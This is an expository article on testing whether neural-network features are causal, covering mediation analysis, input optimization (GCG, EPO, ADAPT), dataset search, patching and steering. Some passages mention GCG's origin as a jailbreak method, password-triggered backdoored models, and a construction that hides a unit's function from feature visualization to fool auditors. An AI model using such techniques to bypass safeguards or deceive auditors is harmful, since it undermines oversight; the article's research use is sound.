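# Input Optimization and Activation Intervention as Evidence That a Feature Is Causal

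## What it means to say that a feature causes behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. A typical finding, such as "this direction is the refusal feature", usually implies a causal claim, that the network refuses because the feature is active. Researchers support such claims in two ways. They collect or construct exciting inputs, which strongly activate the feature, or they change the feature's activation directly and measure the effect on the output. These methods test different things and sometimes lead to different conclusions, so it helps to state the causal claim precisely before weighing the evidence.

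### Activations, directions and log odds

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

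state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the running state instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call that state the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

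The network uses its final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. This total cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the difference between their logits equals the natural logarithm of that ratio. Researchers often use this difference, called the log odds, to measure an effect on the output. A log odds of 2 means that the first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

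A direction is a fixed vector with the same number of entries as the state. Projecting the state onto it gives a number that measures how far the state extends in that direction. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, that someone proposes as a unit of the network's computation, though the proposal may be wrong. Its feature activation is a number, such as that projection, that measures how strongly the feature is present on a given input. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature in the same geometric way and leaves it to further evidence to show whether a given feature means anything.

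Researchers study directions rather than single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, therefore treats any choice of units as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Directions are harder to find, however. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) that a researcher can go through neurons one by one, but needs an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, to find a direction that spans several of them.

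The tool that comes up most is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates a model's state as a sparse sum of learned features. Its encoder takes in the state and outputs one activation per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's decoder vector by that feature's activation and adds the results to approximate the original state. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the summed size of the activations. Nothing forces the encoder's response to a feature to match the feature's decoder vector. Inputs that excite a feature are evidence about the encoder, whereas steering normally uses the decoder vector. Joshi and colleagues add that many different sparse decompositions can reach similar training scores, so a good score does not establish that the SAE has found the units the model computes with.

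### Three statements inside one claim

Put as a chain, the claim that a feature causes behaviour reads: input → feature → output. It contains three statements.

1. Inputs drive the feature. Some change of input changes the feature activation.
2. The feature can drive the output. Setting the feature to a different value changes the output.
3. Inputs drive the output through the feature. The change that an input produces in the feature goes on to change the output.

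The third statement, mediation, is what people normally mean when they say that a network does something because of a feature. It implies the first two statements but does not follow from them, even when both are true.

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) gives a minimal counterexample from biostatistics that carries over easily to features. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on prompts without a date and 2 on prompts with one, and never goes higher on any prompt. Suppose also that a later layer adds 5 to the log odds of some answer when the activation reaches 3, and otherwise adds nothing. Adding a date to the prompt raises the activation, so statement 1 holds. Setting the activation to 3 by hand changes the output, so statement 2 holds. But inputs can only move the activation between 1 and 2, which has no effect on the output. Someone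 who found inputs that excite the feature, and then steered the model with it, would be wrong to conclude from these two results that inputs change the output through the feature.

A more extreme case is a dormant direction. Ordinary inputs do not change the model's activations along it, but an intervention that did would change the output. Statement 2 is therefore true in this case, and statement 1 is false.

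The chain can also fail because its two links hold on different inputs. In another of Miles's constructions, the exposure moves the mediator only in one group of cases, and the mediator moves the outcome only in the other group. A language model example would be a feature that varies with the topic of French prompts, where later layers don't use it, and stays constant on English prompts, where steering it would change the answer. Both effects appear in averages over all prompts, but no single prompt has the whole chain. In such a situation, one popular statistical measure of mediation, which gives each case a mediator value drawn at random from the population, can come close to 1/4 on a yes-or-no outcome, even though the true mediated effect is zero. Defenders of that measure have replied that so complete a lack of overlap would be extremely unusual. That may be a fair assumption for patients,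 but it isn't needed for a network, where one can test both effects on the same prompt.

The first two statements call for separate experiments, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. They kept only components that affected the model's choice of next token, and one of these was a layer 3 feature for "next item in a sequence", with nothing in the diagram feeding into it. Their analysis therefore covered the second arrow, from the feature to the output, but not the first, from the input to the feature. When Mueller reran the same method with that feature's activation as the target, it found upstream detectors for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

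### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013) set out the standard arithmetic of mediation in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001. It compares an original input x with a changed input x′. The feature activation on x is f(x), and Y(x, v) is the log odds when the network runs on x with the feature held at the value v. An undisturbed run on x therefore gives Y(x, f(x)).

- Total effect = Y(x′, f(x′)) − Y(x, f(x)). Replace the whole input and let everything change.
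- Direct effect = Y(x′, f(x)) − Y(x, f(x)). Replace the input but hold the feature at its old value.
- Indirect effect = Y(x, f(x′)) − Y(x, f(x)). Keep the old input and give the feature the value it would have had on the new one.

A "direct" effect here is any effect that bypasses the feature, even if it passes through dozens of layers. In the dates example, adding a date has zero indirect effect, whatever its total effect.

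Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigns about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. The log odds of "he" over "she" therefore rise from about −2.0 to 2.6, a total effect of roughly 4.6 (they used ratios of probabilities instead). To get the indirect effect of one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". They did the same for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. In the small version of GPT-2, on a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

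Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but need not in general. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug might work only together with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the total effect is a full recovery. Similarly, if a feature matters only in combination with another signal, patching the feature alone into the old run leaves the output unchanged.

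The remedy is to also run the comparison from the new input, putting the old feature value back and taking the difference Y(x′, f(x′)) − Y(x′, f(x)). *Causal Abstraction* and Miles define the indirect effect this way, which makes the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. For the patient, the indirect effect then equals the whole recovery. A reported indirect effect is therefore incomplete without the starting run. How much this matters in practice varies. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the simple sum came close to the total in their models.

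A total effect of zero does not rule out mediation either. Mueller retells a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the boulder's total effect is 0, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Its direct effect is −1, because the boulder would kill the hiker if he did not duck. Its indirect effect through ducking, measured with the boulder present, is +1, because ducking saves him. Survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Mueller argues that dependence will usually fail to carry along a chain in neural networks unless the middle link is a bottleneck, because so many paths bypass any one component.

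*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network with a bottleneck, in which information reaches the output only through a set of concept representations, so the direct effect is zero by construction. A single direction in an ordinary residual stream has no such guarantee, because the rest of the state carries information past it. The entire residual stream at one layer, across all token positions, is a bottleneck. Patching all of it from x′ into x reproduces the total effect, which provides a reference for judging a patch of one direction.

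Terminology varies. McGrath and colleagues use "total effect" for the full downstream result of altering one internal component while the input stays the same. They describe a toy circuit in which one component supplies the whole output, but a backup supplies the same amount as soon as someone removes that component. Ablating the component leaves the output unchanged, so its total effect is zero. Real models also compensate for ablation. When the experimenters ablated an attention layer in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence against statement 2.

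### Pearl's three levels and the methods

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with a hierarchy that also comes from Pearl, using refusal as their running example. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. At the level of association, researchers test whether certain activations occur together with refusal. If they do, the activations can be used to predict refusal. At the level of intervention, researchers test whether overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses. If it does, the result supports a claim about that edit under the tested conditions, but it does not show that these activations are the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. At the counterfactual level, researchers take a particular prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request and ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse.

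Prompts count as targets of intervention in this scheme, just as activations do. The scheme's examples all take the model's output as the outcome, but the same reasoning applies when the outcome is a feature's activation. Inputs that excite a feature therefore fit the scheme as interventions on the prompt.

| Method | What the researcher does | Level | Statement it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | Runs the model over a corpus and keeps the examples with the highest feature activation | Association | 1 |
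| Input optimization, or feature visualization | Constructs an input, step by step, so that the feature activation rises | Intervention on the input | 1 |
| Activation patching | Replaces part of the internal state on one input with its value from another input | Intervention on the state | 2 |
| Ablation | Removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its mean or to a resampled value | Intervention on the state | 2 |
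| Steering | Adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the internal state | Intervention on the state | 2 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains a subspace so that patching it produces a desired output | Intervention on the state | 2 |

In one sense every run is an experiment, because the text of a prompt fully determines the activations. Dataset search still sits at the lowest level because the top examples from a corpus share many properties. If all of them are legal contracts, they are also formal and long, and the search alone cannot separate these properties, whereas changing the input on purpose can. Neither method involves the output, so both provide evidence only about the first arrow, from input to feature.

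Steering has the opposite gap. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a control handle. It shows that changing the activation along a direction changes the behaviour, but not whether the model's ordinary computation uses that direction. Patching comes closest to statement 3, because the formula for the indirect effect describes a patch. However, the formula assumes that the direction is a real variable of the computation and can change while the rest of the state stays the same. A patch may create a combination of values that no input would produce.

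Researchers disagree about whether patching ever reaches the counterfactual level. Vig and colleagues think it can, because anyone can rerun a model on the same sentence with and without a change, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Joshi and colleagues answer that a counterfactual requires inferring the hidden circumstances of the case and holding them fixed, and that standard patching skips this step. Vig and colleagues seem right about the network's own variables, because a forward pass has no hidden circumstances left to infer once the prompt and any random sampling are fixed. Joshi and colleagues' objection still applies when a claim names a concept, such as honesty, and treats a direction as the model's variable for it, because rerunning the model cannot by itself show whether the direction is that variable.

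Published claims often go beyond the evidence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read more strongly than their evidence justified. A common pattern was to describe a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The count depends on how strictly one interprets verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues present it as a pilot result.

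## Finding inputs that excite a direction

Evidence for the first arrow, from input to feature, consists of inputs that strongly activate the feature. Researchers search for these inputs in existing text or construct them. They then read a short list of them and guess what they have in common, though both the search and the guess can go wrong.

### Dataset search

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, searched 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, to find the 64 examples that most excited particular neurons in the open model Pythia-12B.

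Dataset search is efficient for surveys because one pass over a corpus finds examples for thousands of features at once. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows the top examples for features in many published SAEs, along with an automatically generated description of each feature. Dataset search is less efficient for a single new direction, since the researcher has to run the whole scan for that direction alone, whereas constructing inputs for one neuron took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

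A corpus also contains only what people have written. Pythia neuron 5 in layer 10 responds to "i.e." and to "for example". It responds even more strongly to the two run together, and also to the misspelling "exmaple". People rarely write the combination, and only a very large scan would find the misspelling.

### From pixels to tokens

Input optimization began with pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The procedure starts from an image of random noise, computes how the activation of a chosen unit would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

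new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Practitioners usually add penalties that favour natural-looking pictures. These make the results easier to read, but they also influence what appears in them, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Some earlier methods optimized the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model and then rounded each vector to the nearest real token, but the rounded prompt could have a low activation. The methods that work today search over real tokens and use the gradient only to guide the search.

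### One token swap

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 to jailbreak models by finding strings of text that make them comply with harmful requests. The same algorithm performs input optimization when the target is a feature's activation instead of the model's output.

1. Write each token of the prompt as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the same result as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a gradient and a look-up does not.
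2. Run the model forward to get the feature activation, then backward to get its gradient with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. This gives a table with one row per position in the prompt and one column per token in the vocabulary.
3. In each row, keep the k tokens with the highest values. A typical k is 512.
4. Create a few dozen candidate prompts. For each, pick a position at random and swap in one of the tokens kept for that position.
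5. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest measured activation.

If g(i, v) is the table's entry for position i and token v, then replacing token a with token b at position i should change the activation by roughly g(i, b) − g(i, a). This estimate is often wrong because it treats the network as linear across a jump that isn't small. In a made-up case, the activation is 2.0 and the entries are 0.1 for the current token, 1.5 for "example" and 1.2 for "eg", so the estimated gains are 1.4 and 1.1. The forward passes might return activations of 2.3 for "example" and 3.1 for "eg", so the algorithm would keep "eg".

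Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the gradient's estimate is on 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They generated new swaps along old optimization runs and recorded the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation. These swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. When they drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions instead, many good tokens had poor gradient ranks. The gradient therefore shortens the list of candidates a little and occasionally points to an excellent token, but most of the selection happens through the forward passes.

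### Evolutionary prompt optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues extended it into evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluency. The objective is:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ H(m(t_≤i), t_{i+1}), summed over i = 0, …, n − 1

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the feature activation, and m(t_≤i) is the model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The average of H is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight λ is how much the activation must rise to offset an increase of 1 in this average. With λ = 2, a change that raises the average by 1 improves the objective only if it also raises the activation by more than 2.

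Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Twelve-token slices of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40), with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat text with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

No single λ suits every feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt using GCG's token swap. For each λ, it then keeps the highest-scoring of all 256 variants. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

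The result is a set of prompts in which higher activation comes with lower fluency, sometimes much lower. For one layer 2 neuron, the highest activation among prompts with a perplexity under 100 was 2.6. The highest overall was 6.7, on a prompt with a perplexity of about 157,000.

EPO and GCG both get stuck in local optima, prompts that no single swap improves but that are far from the best available. EPO therefore restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a λ at random, keeps only the best of its eight prompts for that λ, and rebuilds the set from that prompt.

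### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to avoid the same weakness. It starts with a beam search, which grows many prompts in parallel from single tokens and keeps only the best at each length. The search appends tokens to which the model assigns high probability, or inserts them in the middle. The insertions matter because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a feature responded only to "foo", an append-only search would end up with "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before the last "foo".

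The algorithm then runs 25 rounds of swaps, choosing in each round with equal probability between GCG's gradient-guided swap and a swap drawn from the model's own predictions. It divides its ten prompts into three groups, and a prompt from one group cannot displace another group's best. This prevents copies of a single early success from filling the whole set. A fluency penalty has little weight at first and increases gradually.

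On 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than beam search alone on 84.0%. GCG did comparatively well in early layers and beam search in late ones, which is consistent with the two methods failing on different features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO because it counts only activation, while EPO also optimizes for fluent prompts.

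### Choices that shape the result

A feature has an activation at every token of a prompt, so the researcher has to choose whether to raise the highest activation, the average, or the value at the last token. The maximum suits a feature that responds to a single word. The average favours text that keeps the feature active throughout, so it better suits a feature such as "this text is in French". Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *ContextBench*, tried the maximum and the average and found that the maximum worked better, though much of the difference may come from how they chose their corpus examples (discussed below).

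Researchers disagree about whether optimized prompts should be fluent. Thompson and colleagues favor fluency because fluent prompts are easier to interpret, and Graham and colleagues add that such prompts are more likely to occur in real use. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency helps. When they added a fluency penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, higher penalty weights led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, also scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the scores, but prompts with higher activations tended to score better, even among GCG's unconstrained prompts (a correlation of 0.645).

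That is decent evidence that the prompts can be readable without a penalty. It is weaker evidence that they show what the feature responds to. The raters had first seen an explanation and the top corpus examples, so they could not give a 5 to a prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus.

Prompt length limits what the search can find. A ten-token prompt is too short for a feature that depends on a paragraph of context. Swapping one token at a time also limits the search. If the ideal prompt contains a word that the model splits into two tokens, swapping in either half alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the algorithm may never reach the whole word. Graham and colleagues try to get around this problem with two variants of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically asks another language model, GPT-4o, to write new candidates based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting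 freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a few others at random, and uses a model that can fill gaps to rewrite the rest.

| Setting | EPO (Thompson and colleagues) | EPO variants (Graham and colleagues) | GCG as run by Cardoso and colleagues | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 12 | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds of swaps | 300 | 150 | 50 | 25, after a beam search |
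| Prompts kept | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Fluency weight | 0.1 to 10 | A range of values | None | Rises to at most 3 |
| Protection against local optima | Restart every 30 rounds | Three random starting texts, outside rewriting | Six independent prompts | Three separate groups |

### Optimized text against corpus examples

ContextBench contains the most systematic comparison of the two approaches. It uses 205 SAE features picked by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and rates each as low, medium or high on three scales: how often it is active, how varied its activating words are, and whether it responds to single tokens or to whole passages. Each of the 27 combinations has at least two features. ContextBench excludes features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

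For each feature, they compared optimized prompts with the top corpus examples from Neuronpedia. They also gave GPT-4o the feature's published description and those examples, and asked it to write text that would excite the feature. They counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The detailed results cover the 102 Gemma features.

| Method | Share of features on which it beat the corpus examples, by highest activation |
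|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% |

These numbers depend on the target, so they are not decisive. When the experimenters optimized and scored the average activation instead, EPO beat the corpus examples on 67% of features, EPO-Assist on 58% and EPO-Inpainting on 50%. Even this comparison favored the optimizers, because Neuronpedia selects its examples by their highest activation, not their average.

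Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one found in the corpus. On this scale, EPO's prompts averaged 3.1 and EPO-Inpainting's averaged 3.8. But one corpus example scored 35, when none should exceed 1. The stored maximum and the recomputed activation evidently didn't always match, so the win rates are safer to rely on than these ratios.

The fluency limit is also loose, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues used a stricter limit of 6 when they tried to raise the projection onto 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile when it had no fluency limit, but did slightly worse than the scan with the limit. Random directions may be harder to excite with ordinary text than SAE features are, so this result doesn't contradict the one for SAE features. But the claim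 that optimized text beats the corpus is incomplete unless it specifies a fluency limit and a target.

Still, constructed inputs can correct a description. For one feature in ContextBench, Neuronpedia's description was misleading because the feature mostly responded to the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description and wrote text that activated the feature weakly, while the EPO methods, which had no description, found text that activated it strongly. For another feature, the corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but naming famous people from the past excited it more. GPT-4o's failure suggests that any description can be tested easily by writing new text that fits it and measuring the activation.

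### Local optima

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron described above, changing only the random start. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Nearly all the prompts that excited the neuron above 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts excited it less strongly. A single run that reached only 2.4 would therefore not have revealed the pattern.

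Fixing the starting prompt doesn't solve this, because the swaps are also chosen at random. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt on 50 mostly difficult features, and the final activations typically differed by 20% of the corpus maximum. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Researchers can check for this variation by running many starts and reporting the spread. EPO also accepts starting prompts from the user, and top corpus examples are an obvious choice for some of them.

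Local optima also limit what we can conclude from a failed search. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret password, then used EPO to look for prompts that produced the wrong answers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password, because a partly correct password doesn't improve the score. A search aimed at a direction inside the model did far better on a related task. So failing to find an input that excites a direction is weak evidence that the direction is dormant, since such an input may exist but swapping one token at a time may not reach it.

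### Unnatural inputs

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to construct prompts that make a model produce the same continuation as a given natural prompt. Where they had access to the training text, the constructed prompts relied on rarer tokens. In most of the models they tested, a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a handful of activations. These prompts were optimized for outputs rather than for a feature, but both kinds of optimization swap tokens in the same way, so prompts optimized for a feature without a fluency penalty probably have similar oddities.

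Strange text would be harmless if it reached the feature by the same route as ordinary text. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated with images that it need not. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and trained a classifier E to output 1 on natural photographs and 0 on the synthetic images that arise during optimization. Then they wired up a new unit A, which amounts to:

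A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and k is a very large constant. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term vanishes and A responds to feathers. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and the optimized images show donuts. A small change would let the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Modifying every unit in the last layer of an image classifier this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

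A separate trick needed no classifier. Optimized images push activations well beyond anything that photographs produce, so the experimenters added units that stay inactive up to that level and take over above it. Optimizing an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change. Prompts optimized to excite a feature in a language model often push its activation above the corpus maximum too, so someone could probably hide a feature's function in the same way, which matters when an auditor examines a model that somebody else trained.

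Few people will face a sabotaged network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered classifier. They optimized images for its output units and compared, layer by layer, the activations from these images with those from photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored about 0, meaning they were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes were. Their scores rose only in the last third.

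This check can be run on text by comparing the model's activations in the layers before the feature on optimized prompts and on ordinary passages that excite the same feature. A poor match means that the prompts may excite the feature through a path that ordinary text rarely uses. A good match is necessary for the prompts to be representative, but does not prove that they are. The evidence for separate paths is also weaker in language models than in image models. When Melamed and colleagues zeroed the activations that best separated optimized from natural prompts, this impaired both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so the difference in activations didn't amount to a separate mechanism.

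Geirhos and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about predicting a unit's activation on other inputs when one knows only exactly which inputs give its highest and lowest activations. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for every network there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much more predictable. The theorem also no longer applies if a researcher measures the feature on moderate examples as well. The "example" neuron, whose behaviour changes around an activation of 5, is a good reason to take those measurements.

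### One neuron, several meanings

Natural text avoids these oddities but can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. They looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the last layer in each of several corpora. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have supported a confident but different label for the neuron.

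This neuron was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the experimenters had chosen them.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% |

The top sentences for a random direction (middle row) looked as meaningful as those for a neuron, even though nobody proposes a random direction as a unit of the network's computation. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore almost no evidence that a direction is special.

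Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. First, different corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ in kind between corpora. Second, similar sentences sit close together in that space, so the ten furthest along a direction often come from one cluster and share a topic unrelated to the direction. Third, people readily see patterns, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many per set as others.

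They also found that some directions have a stable meaning. They checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily along a neuron's direction. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus, but only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora. That 1.9% is far more than chance would give, and the drop from the single-corpus figures gives an idea of how many single-corpus findings would fail to carry over.

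One proposed remedy for this illusion is to repeat the search on several corpora. A single varied corpus may also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many sources, and the top prompts for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion can still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. SAE features may not be immune either, given ContextBench's celebrity feature. Random directions are a good control in any case because they are easy to generate.

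### Can people use the evidence to predict anything?

Someone who understands what excites a feature should be able to predict how a change of input will affect it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants and an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit, and then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square of uniform colour covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. The experimenters placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least.

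| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 68% |
| Top photographs from the dataset | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with no guide did better because the important part of a photograph is often the main object. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time. The guides clearly helped, but only slightly, and the difference between optimized images and photographs was not statistically significant. Two of the experimenters also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

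The experiment used a square of fixed size, which is a crude edit, and some units had no recognisable theme in any of the images. It also studied image classifiers, and a sentence may be easier to reason about than a patch of texture. But the design carries over directly to text. Before trusting a description of a feature, a researcher can write down how several new edits should change its activation, measure the changes, and compare the predictions' score with that of someone who has not seen the exciting inputs.

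### Random networks and "causal grounding"

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that apparently responded to human emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from machine learning, in which a method produces a plausible explanation of an untrained network with random weights. It includes SAEs, which other researchers have used to find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialized transformers.

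Cardoso and colleagues cite this paper to argue for input optimization. They write that correlational methods can produce such explanations even for random networks, whereas their approach "constructs inputs that cause activation". They call this advantage causal grounding.

If an algorithm swaps a token and the activation goes up, the swap caused the increase, so the claim is right about the first causal link, from input to feature. A list of corpus examples can't show which property raises the activation when several always occur together.

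The finished prompt shows that the whole string excites the feature, but not which tokens are responsible, because dozens of swaps may have changed every token from the starting point. To find out which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token in turn and recorded how far the activation fell. If every replacement at a position destroys the activation, the exact token matters, but if only some do, the type of word may matter instead.

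The contrast with correlational methods is also weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists causal methods, including the search for circuits by intervention, among those that can explain random networks. Input optimization doesn't require a direction to be meaningful either. EPO raised the projection onto random directions in every layer of Pythia that Thompson and colleagues tried. The appropriate check is to run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, then test whether descriptions from the trained network predict activations on new text better than descriptions from the random copy. A less drastic control scrambles only one block of layers, or uses an early training checkpoint, to find out where the pattern comes from.

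EPO doesn't show that a feature causally affects the model's answer, because its objective has no term for that effect. It could find prompts that excite a direction just as easily if every later layer ignored that direction.

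## Patching, ablating and steering along a direction

Testing the second arrow, from feature to output, means changing the feature's activation inside the network while the prompt stays the same. Patching, ablation and steering all do this with one operation. Let h be the state at some layer and token position, and d the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The feature activation is the projection f = d · h, and every intervention computes:

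new state = h + (new activation − f) × d

This moves the state along d and leaves everything at right angles to d alone. The interventions differ only in the new activation.

- Patching uses f(x′), the activation at the matching position of another prompt x′.
- Ablation uses zero, the average over a set of prompts, or the value on a randomly drawn prompt.
- Steering uses f + α for a chosen strength α, so the formula reduces to h + αd.

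For an SAE feature, the encoder computes the activations and the decoder vector replaces d. Adding only the difference between the edited and original SAE reconstructions to the state preserves the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The experiment itself has the same steps each time:

1. Run the model undisturbed and record the feature activation and the log odds.
2. Run it again, overwrite the state at the chosen layer and positions, and let all later layers recompute.
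3. Subtract the first log odds from the second.
4. Repeat over many prompts, and with control directions.

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for the output. Steering tests whether changing the feature is sufficient to change the output. Patching tests whether copying the feature's value from one input to another also transfers the first input's effect. Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different answers for the same prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured both in a small model built like GPT-2, treating each MLP neuron and each attention channel as a number multiplying a fixed direction. In the main model, removing 13 of these components changed the predicted token, while keeping 8 components and setting all others at that position to zero was enough to produce the original token.

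### Patching and its yardstick

A good pair of prompts differs in only one respect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) paired true statements with false ones that had the same subject and wording but a different attribute, and asked four models to answer "True" or "False". In Llama 3 8B, giving one MLP neuron the value it had on the partner statement reduced the margin in favour of the correct answer, summed over the two statements, from 7.78 to 3.67.

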